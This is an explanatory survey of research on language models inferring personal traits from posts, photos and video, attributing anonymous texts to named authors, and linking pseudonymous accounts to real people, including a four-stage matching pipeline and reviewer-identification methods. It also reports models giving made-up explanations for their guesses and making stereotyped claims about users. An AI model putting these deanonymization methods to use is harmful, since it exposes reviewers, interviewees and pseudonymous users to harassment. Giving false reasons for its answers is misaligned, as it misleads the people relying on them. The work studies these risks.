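| Trait | GPT-4, real Reddit, simple prompt | GPT-4, SynthPAI, simple prompt | GPT-5, SynthPAI, simple prompt | GPT-5, SynthPAI, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
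| Current location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

With the simple prompt, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added less than five points on every trait. AutoProfiler added 19 points on occupation and 13 on age. GPT-5 came out after SynthPAI was published and may have been trained on it, but that probably doesn't explain AutoProfiler's advantage, since AutoProfiler improved GPT-4's results by about as much.

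### Speech and pictures

Transcripts contain some cues to a speaker's traits, even without the voice. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers. Models received samples from two people and had to judge whether the two shared a trait. When the samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 38% of the time on sex and Llama-3.3-70B 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also beat chance on accent, but not clearly on age. These signals are weak compared with the Reddit results, although comparing two strangers is harder than reading one person's history.

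Photos can reveal traits even when they show nobody recognisable. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) describes VPI-COCO, a set of photos labelled by how strongly each one points to various traits. For photos without an identifiable person, the dataset lists 230 strong cues, including 58 to location, 52 to sex and 42 to income. Only 16 concern age, marital status or health. These counts don't show how often a model would guess correctly.

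Several photos together can reveal more than any one of them. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues collected ten photos from each of 251 volunteers, who supplied the true answers for 12 traits. Their system, HolmesEye, describes each photo, compares photos in groups of three, and then runs follow-up queries on any trait still unresolved. It improved average accuracy by 10.8% over earlier methods, and did 15.0% better than human guessers on abstract traits such as personality type. But the volunteers had chosen photos that subtly reflected their traits, so a random selection from someone's phone might reveal less.

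Models also do well on video. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China, and the models outperformed human guessers on every trait. Most of the videos showed people, but the cues to income lay mainly in the objects around them. The models' explanations were less reliable than their guesses. The models often cited objects such as mobile phones as evidence, even though those objects made their guesses less accurate.

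### Inference or stereotype

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess who had written each of 212 questions that contain no personal cues. For a question about what to know before going on a cruise, a model guessed that the writer was a woman, because women supposedly like to plan ahead, and white, because white people take more cruises. It also guessed that the writer was well-off, educated and from a city.

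GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 offered guesses for almost every question, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Across the models, the usual guess was a white, well-off, educated man from a city. Some of these guesses may be statistically sensible. If most people who take cruises are white, "white" is the best guess for a writer who took a cruise, but it is based only on cruise passengers in general.

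The prompt in that test asked for guesses, but models also make unsupported claims about users when nobody asks them to infer anything. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's flat. Another model judged each claim about the user. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 31% of claims had no basis and 10.5% relied on stereotypes. Some of the tasks are hard to do without inventing details, so everyday rates may be lower.

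Models are also poor at detecting their own unsupported claims. When prompted to check its answers, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported.

### Testing the accuracy figures

The labels in the Reddit study are readers' guesses, so the 85.5% measures agreement with people rather than truth. Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the data. The two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those. The labels are therefore consistent, but two readers can make the same mistake. SynthPAI gives some idea of how often readers are wrong, because its profiles are invented and the true traits are known. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that human labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. They then removed the labels that did not match, so the published benchmark, like the Reddit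 one, leaves out traits that readers could not work out.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their own Reddit data has no true answers to check against. Two of them reviewed a sample of 1,000 AutoProfiler inferences and accepted every one that it had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for certainty. But about 98% of its inferences had such a rating, so the ratings are little help in identifying doubtful ones.

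The team also tested AutoProfiler on tweets by academics and doctoral students, whose details could be checked against public web pages. They masked names, places and numbers in the tweets first. With GPT-5, about 90% of AutoProfiler's guesses were right. This is better evidence, although it covers only the traits AutoProfiler reported, and only people who write publicly about their work.

A program can also score well by always guessing the most common value. If 80% of a forum's users are men, a program that always answers "male" is right 80% of the time. Staab and colleagues best answer this objection with a test on tweets from 1,900 authors, using labels from an earlier research competition. The competition's data had equal numbers of men and women, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 90%. The best competition entry, which was trained for the task but tested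 on different authors, scored 82%. This test answers both objections for sex, but not for the other seven traits. For some of those, the team showed that GPT-4 could do better than always guessing the most common value when given census facts such as a person's job and area, but that is a different task from inferring traits from comments.

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) tested simple classifiers on traits that Reddit users had stated themselves. The classifiers scored higher than always guessing the most common group, by 0.25 for sex and 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits. Those margins are less impressive than they look, because the measure, macro F1, averages a score from 0 to 1 over the groups and so heavily penalises a program that always names the same one. With two equal groups, a coin toss would beat that program by 0.17. The researchers also searched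 for promising combinations of forum and trait before the final test, which probably raised the results.

### Where models remain weak

Income, education and age have the lowest scores in the SynthPAI results, even with GPT-5 and AutoProfiler. On the real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 often guessed "low income" for people with no income, and a second guess raised its income accuracy from 62.5% to 87%. Only 40 people had a usable income label, so the true first-guess accuracy could be between about 47% and 76% from sampling error alone.

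Some traits are hard to score because people disagree about them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had people judge what could be inferred from 65 photos. Agreement was above 90% for objective matters such as medical information, but only 55–68% for more subjective ones such as ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. The poor results for age in podcast transcripts may have a similar cause. Software had estimated the speakers' ages from their voices, and its age groups matched the majority view of three human listeners only 64% of the time.

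## Naming the author of an unsigned text

Authorship attribution tries to name the writer of a text, and statisticians were attempting it long before language models existed. The best-known case is *The Federalist*, a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 arguing for ratification of the United States Constitution. The essays appeared under a shared pen name, and Alexander Hamilton and James Madison later both claimed several of them. In a 1964 book, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted function words such as "upon", "by" and "to", which people use at a fairly steady rate whatever their subject. They compared the rates in the disputed essays with those in each man's undisputed essays, and concluded that Madison had written the disputed ones.

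Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can identify an author only with a list of candidates and samples of each one's writing. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and several colleagues studied stylometry at the scale of the internet, where the list can include anyone with a blog. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) write in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* that standard techniques remain uncomfortably accurate even with many candidates. But these methods can't name someone whose signed writing is missing from the samples.

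Early tests of language models still used a list of candidate authors. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes three tasks: closed-set attribution, where the author is on the list; open-set attribution, where the author may not be; and verification, where the model decides whether two texts have the same author. In one verification test, GPT-4-turbo judged 200 pairs of Guardian articles. Half the pairs shared an author but not a topic, and half shared a topic but not an author, so judging by topic would give the wrong answer. The model identified 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it labelled as same-author were correct.

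By 2026, a user could paste in a single text and ask who wrote it, and a model could often answer without a list of candidates or samples of their writing. The samples were already in its training data, so the candidates were in effect everyone whose writing it had learned to recognise.

### Kelsey Piper's test and its repetitions

Piper tries new models on her unpublished drafts. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 attributed to her 125 words about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television series. She had turned the model's memory off and used incognito mode. She reports in The Argument that she got the same answer through the API, and that a friend got it on his own computer. She points out that the start of a political column narrows the list of likely authors, so she also tried other kinds of writing.

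| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Kelsey Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K. J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Not reported |

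Identifying Piper from the old essay is the most surprising result, because she thinks her prose was far worse when she wrote it. But the essay describes competitive debating, and she concedes that the models may have used that as a clue, since she has written about debating elsewhere.

The method failed on friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, Opus 4.7 named two other members of the channel, including Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third. Piper concludes that people pick up habits of style from their circle, so a model can name someone from the circle of a writer it doesn't know.

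Other writers repeated the test, including Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, who used her unpublished work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. To identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel from almost 20 years ago and 1,132 words of a science-fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. Her test is better evidence than the one in Semafor, which used a published book.

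In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Patrick Stevens, a self-described very minor internet personality, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two paragraphs he wrote about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. A day later, under what he believed were the same conditions, the success rate had fallen from about 90% to about 15%. Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy also reported mixed results. One reader's four attempts all failed. Another, Kaj Sotala, asked only for the native language of a passage's author, and the model also named him.

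In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named him when it did guess. The newer model is unlikely to have learned less about him, so the later stages of its training may have suppressed the ability or discouraged its use. A failed guess is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't recognise someone.

Readers have good reasons to distrust a collection of anecdotes like this. One commenter suggested that a thousand people might try the test in a week, and that the ten who succeed would declare that anonymity is over while the other 990 say nothing. In Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, which is named after a nickname for the skill, several reports have titles to the effect that Claude can identify a particular person.

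A reader of Piper's article raised a more specific objection. Piper is known for asking models to guess authors, which few other people do. If the training data included such exchanges, the model might treat any request to name an author as a sign that Piper had sent it, which would raise the prior odds on her name regardless of the text. The reader thought this would explain the results for both the old essay and the friend's messages. Piper's precautions wouldn't rule it out, because the requests sent by her friend and through the programmers' interface were of the same kind. This explanation can't easily account for the model naming McArdle or Stevens, but it may partly explain why the model correctly named Piper.

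Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that a model that recognises only Piper's niche will still name her, because she is the best-known writer in it. Mills has blogged for more than ten years, but Claude could not identify Mills as the author of a recent post, even though the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Answering these objections requires a large sample of writers, rather than a set of volunteers who came forward because a model had named them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, uses such a sample, with two kinds of text that a model could not have memorised along with the author's name.

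The private texts were peer reviews, the reports in which researchers anonymously assess each other's papers. The larger set has 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference, had an ethics board's approval to study these reviews and did not share them with the rest of the team. The smaller set has 398 reviews, which came from four of the co-authors and two doctoral students.

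The recent texts all went online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They consist of 1,559 signed reviews from journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November, but its training data ends in June.

The researchers removed names, author biographies and similar giveaways from each text, but left in citations of the writer's own work. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers asked each model to name the author, or give the username for Reddit texts, even if it was unsure. They also asked for a list of observations with quotations, an explanation of what decided its answer, and a confidence level between 0 and 1.

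A name generally had to match exactly, apart from titles, accents and punctuation. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For ICML, the researchers also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names, which raised Fable 5.2's score from 50.2% to 55.5%. They checked the additional matches and found few false ones.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
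|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

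The objection about guessing games doesn't apply to the ICML result, since thousands of reviewers can't all be known for playing one. The result also shows that AI can identify writers who aren't famous. But machine-learning researchers publish a great deal online, and other reviewers were harder to name. Fable 5.2 identified 78% of reviewers for the Nature family of journals, who tend to be prominent, but only 21% of journal reviewers overall. The overall figure is low partly because of AI-written reviews, which carry little of the reviewer's style. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled about half of the journal reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2's accuracy was 39% when those were excluded.

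The overall 31% for Reddit comments overstates the risk to a typical user in the sample, because active users contribute more comments and Fable 5.2 identified them more often. It named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, compared with 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. The answers were usernames, so a correct one links a comment to an account but doesn't necessarily reveal a person's legal name.

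### How far to trust a confident answer

Someone trying to identify a writer can ignore the model's low-confidence guesses. On the recent texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Discarding the rest would lose only about a fifth of the names it got right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

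This depends on the model. At the same 25% threshold, just over half of Gemini 4 Argon's answers were right, compared with only 7% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five models.

Repeating the question is another way to check an answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 29.9% to 31.1%, but the model gave the same name every time for only a third of comments. Of those answers, 77% were right, because when the model didn't recognise a writer it tended to give a different wrong name on each run. For about 12% of comments, it gave the right name in some runs but not in others, which helps explain why people who try the test once or twice on their own writing report such different results.

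### What makes a writer recognisable

Outsiders can't inspect these models' training data to see how much of a person's writing it contains, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it had rated 3. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories and 78% of journal reviews by writers it had rated as well known to it, but under 2% of texts by writers it had rated as unknown.

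Opus 5.5's own familiarity rating predicted which Reddit accounts it would identify better than the account's activity over the previous year did. The rating had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for activity. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random account that was identified above a random one that wasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This fits the failures on Piper's friends and on Mills. A person's writing style can identify them only if there is a record to compare it with, even if it is nearly as unique as a fingerprint, as FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) describes it. Story writers with more readers tended to have such a record. Fable 5.2 named every author in the sample whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and 4% of those without a profile there.

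An imitation test suggests that Opus 5.5 stores something like a profile of the writers it knows. The researchers gave the model a username and a forum and asked for two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. Because one model both wrote and judged the imitations, this doesn't show that they would fool a human reader.

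Longer texts are easier to attribute, though the samples are small. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 14% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of 30 stories over 4,000 words. In the six people's private reviews, it was right for 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers. Familiarity with an author's writing can make up for a short text, as with McArdle's eulogy.

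Self-citation has long helped identify anonymous authors. In 2003, Hill and Provost identified papers' authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone, according to Desai and colleagues. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who had cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews cited the reviewer's own work, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes.

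A model might also name a paper's author by knowing who works on the topic. To measure this, the researchers took 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written and gave Opus 5.5 increasing amounts of each. When they gave it only the topic, they asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who work on the problem, and explained that they were not asking who wrote the paper. Any co-author counted as correct.

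| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Named a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Much of the model's success comes from abstracts describing a problem and an approach in enough detail to point to a particular group. The increase from 53% to 76% doesn't reflect style alone, because the full text also adds arguments, methods and citations, and because the question changed. Reviews are different because the reviewer did not choose the topic. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself.

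Extra reasoning helps most with writers who are only slightly familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy at four reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model works before it answers.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
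| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The model recognises very familiar writers almost at once, and longer reasoning seems to help it recall less familiar ones. Reasoning can't recover what the model never learned, which would explain why accuracy on unfamiliar accounts stayed near zero. The main results used the high reasoning setting rather than the maximum, so they probably understate how many slightly familiar writers Fable 5.2 could name.

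### Peer review with a list of suspects

Anonymous review is meant to let researchers criticise a paper without fear of its authors. During the 2026 review cycle at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, a website flaw exposed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions. Wang and Luo (2026) write in *ECHO* that reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed.

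Conferences often publish their reviewers' names, so an author who wants to know who rejected a paper can start with a list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues added the 3,672 names on ICML's public list to the prompt for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model found about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found. But the researchers had told the model that the reviewer was always on the list, so for the remaining 16% of reviews, any name it chose from the list would have been wrong.

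Anonymous peer review, which many venues use to hide authors' names from reviewers, is vulnerable too. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-72B by giving it a paper's title, its abstract and five possible authors, four of them decoys from the same field. The model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty researchers who did the same task with five papers each managed 11%, perhaps because better-known names among the decoys misled them. Because the researchers scored below chance, comparing the model with chance is safer than citing its fourfold advantage over people.

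Unlike these attacks, Wang and Luo's system, ECHO, doesn't rely on what the model already knows about the candidates. Many conferences require people who submit papers to review other submissions, and some publish the papers, the anonymous reviews and the authors' replies. ECHO takes one review and looks for the reviewer's own submission among the other papers. It first compares the review with each paper's abstract and reply, looking for shared ideas and technical terms. It then masks the technical terms, numbers and citations in the review and the replies, and compares the remaining function words, punctuation and sentence structure. Finally, a language model rereads the 20 best candidates.

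With a typical pool of 414 submissions, ECHO ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews, or 56.4% with a stronger language model in the last step. Random ranking would do so for 0.5%. The test used 298 signed journal reviews with the names removed. The reviewer's paper was always in the pool, which wouldn't always be true at a conference. A correct match also identifies only a paper, which may have several authors. But it can expose a doctoral student with a single submission, whom Fable 5.2 would probably not recognise.

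### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Models readily explain their guesses, and the explanations often sound like reasoning from clues. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed "Lost Child", a story in The New Yorker, to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It cited sentences without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist argument about income and happiness, and British spelling.

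Piper thought the models' reasons for their guesses were often nonsense. Claude justified one guess by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. ChatGPT's explanation for the college essay was that its author would clearly grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She suspects that the models detect tiny habits of style and then give made-up explanations. Similarly, Claude cited earlier writing by Sotala on subjects he was fairly sure he had never covered.

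Desai and colleagues found much more accurate explanations. They extracted claims about the outside world, such as claims about a researcher's publications, from what four models had written about ICML reviews. Gemini 4 Argon then checked the claims using Google Search. Of the 5,414 it could assess, it judged 95.9% supported. Argon was itself one of the four models, and Fable 5.2 was not. This check did not cover most of what the models wrote. The 20,000 explanations contained 107,645 observations but only 8,448 claims that anyone could look up, because the rest described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer.

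The two findings are compatible, partly because the models and texts differed, and partly because a true statement need not be the reason for an answer. Suppose a model recognises an economist by the rhythm of her sentences, but explains its answer by saying that the review uses British spelling and that she studied in Leeds. Both statements are true, but the model would still name her if the spelling were American. To find out whether a cue mattered, a researcher has to change only that cue and see whether the answer changes.

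The study includes one experiment of this kind, on a different task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for human-written texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text to be older than modern language models. The researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 and asked again. If the dates had been decisive, many verdicts should have switched from human to AI. Opus 5.5 switched one verdict on who wrote the prose and two on who had the ideas, the same numbers as when the researchers reran the unchanged texts. DeepSeek switched 29 of its verdicts on the ideas, compared with 8 on a rerun, so the dates did affect its verdicts.

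Opus 5.5's date argument was therefore often true but seldom necessary. It may still have influenced the verdicts, since a verdict based on several cues can stay the same when one is removed. However, on texts where an AI had written up a person's ideas, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 80% of the time overall but only 35% of the time when it used the date argument. If dates rarely caused its verdicts, it probably misjudged those texts for other reasons and then cited the date to justify its conclusion.

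Nobody appears to have run such a test on the naming of human authors. The closest evidence is that accuracy falls when another AI paraphrases the text, which suggests that wording matters but doesn't show which features of it do. The explanations do help predict whether an answer is right. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it described the general format of a review. A vague explanation is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, but writers can't use even a convincing one to work out which habits to change.

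### Naming the lab behind an AI-written text

AI models leave recognisable habits in their writing too. Desai and colleagues asked models to identify the source of 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight. It named the exact model just 11% of the time, usually choosing an older one from the same developer instead. But when Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, because it attributed many texts by other developers' models to Claude, including nearly all of those by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance.

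## Matching an anonymous account or transcript to a real person

A model can recognise someone's style only if it has learned something about their writing. With a web search, it can use the ordinary facts people mention to identify them even if it has never seen their prose. Lermen and colleagues give a city, a job, a conference and a niche hobby as examples, and point out that the combination is often unique.

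Suppose that over two years, the owner of an anonymous account mentions leaving a hospital laboratory for a start-up, speaking at a small conference in Ghent and adopting a three-legged greyhound. The conference programme lists 60 speakers. Professional profiles show that four of them moved from a hospital to a start-up at about the right time, and one of the four appears with the dog on a greyhound charity's website. The owner can be identified because each fact also appears next to a name on a public page, even though none of these pages mentions the account.

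Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 real ChatGPT conversations and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent identified only one person. Rough location and affiliation left a large group of candidates, and a job role and research topic narrowed it to a particular field. Clues about publications left a few people, and the timing of events in the chats fitted only one person's career. The researchers could confirm that the agent was right because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people.

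### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. If the project led to a paper, the authors' names are on it.

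Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the 24 transcripts in which scientists discussed published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating to matches for seven transcripts. Li checked these against the papers by hand and accepted six. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier work by many of the same people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

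Finding the paper does not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. The six matches give a success rate of 25% for the 24 transcripts searched, but only 5% for the 125 scientists.

Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed 11 names. The researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles, and judged the other nine correct. The dataset doesn't include the scientists' real names, so these counts depend on the researchers' judgement. Like Li, Ko and colleagues found six matches, but they cannot tell whether these are the same six people, because neither study disclosed the names.

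Two further studies, both co-authored by Li, searched all 1,250 transcripts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) reran the search up to four times and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. This filters out lucky guesses, but it can miss mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) counted cases with verifiable evidence, including some where the evidence pointed only to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

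| Study | Transcripts searched | Matches | Basis for accepting a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | Comparison with the paper by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | Comparison with the person's profile by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists | 6 | Several cues plus public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Same person in at least three of four runs |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | Expert review, small groups included |

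A match could harm the people interviewed. Li found participants who admitted they lacked confidence in their technical skills, criticised collaborators or described uses of AI that might break a journal's or employer's rules. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to publication. More participants may become identifiable as the projects they described are published.

### A test with known answers

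To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they could identify. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions from strangers, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an invented interview for each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Because a model wrote the interviews, the subjects' own writing style could not reveal their identities.

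The five best set-ups named the right person for 47–48% of transcripts. Three open-weight models did so for 15–28% even without web search, so their training had already given them enough information about those people to identify them from the facts.

The order in which a name appears in the model's queries and in the search results shows whether it came from memory or from the web. In 22% of transcripts, Kimi K3 searched for the right person by name before any result had mentioned them. In another 19%, it did so only after a result had named them. Without the search tool, the model still identified the person in 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second. Blocking search would therefore prevent only about half of this model's successes.

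For cases that do depend on search, the hard part is finding a page with the right name on it. When the name appeared in the results, models answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53% of transcripts.

### Linking accounts in four stages

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses, but kept details such as employers, universities and hobbies. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and abstained in nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

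The agent did less well on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. It named a smaller share of the 36 people who had discussed software careers, nine correctly and one wrongly, probably because many of their posts mentioned no particular employer or project.

An agent on the open web relies on a search engine that researchers can't inspect, so the team also built a system that searches a fixed pool of accounts. Its four stages are extract, search, reason and calibrate.

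In the extract stage, a language model reduces a person's posts to a short profile. For general Reddit histories, the model prioritizes facts that are unusual and likely to last, such as a profession, a town or a long-standing hobby. A temporary job search is less useful because it may not appear in the person's other account.

In the search stage, the system converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Profiles with similar content get similar numbers, so the system can quickly find the closest candidates among tens of thousands, even if one profile contains "paediatric nurse" and the other "I work on a children's ward".

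In the reason stage, a language model reads a shortlist of the closest candidates and chooses the most likely match. In some of the tests, a stronger model then checks only that choice, which costs much less than having it read every profile.

In the calibrate stage, the system decides which matches are strong enough to report. It either asks the model for a confidence score or has a model compare proposed matches two at a time and ranks them by the results.

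In the main test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. This resembles the task of someone who knows a person's name and wants to find what they post under a pseudonym. In two other tests, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in half and tried to match the halves. One test separated posts in a large film forum from posts in five smaller ones, and the other separated earlier posts from later ones, with a year's gap between them. For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for matching Netflix ratings.

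| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, between film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, before and after | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from the reason stage. Search alone reached only 4.4% recall at 99% precision. The film test was harder because the system had only opinions about films to work with, and because almost half of the users had only one film in common between their two halves. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for those users and 48% for users with ten or more films in common between their halves.

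The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a few confident mistakes can change it a lot. It corresponds to about 445 correct names, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. This may be why the same paper's test of pool size gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision.

### How results change with a larger pool

In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their measurements:

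recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the success rate by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though the larger pool is more than a thousand times the size of any the team tested. A similar extrapolation from the before-and-after Reddit test gives about 35% for a million candidates, and the researchers advise reading that figure with large margins of error. All of these figures apply only if every target has a match in the pool.

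### The end of practical obscurity

The time and money an investigation required used to protect most pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity and argue that language models have removed it. Their agent takes minutes to do work that could take an investigator hours, and it costs one to four dollars per profile. At that price, trying all 89,000 Hacker News accounts would cost between $89,000 and $356,000. A company or government could afford this, and someone with a grudge against a single user would need only a few dollars.

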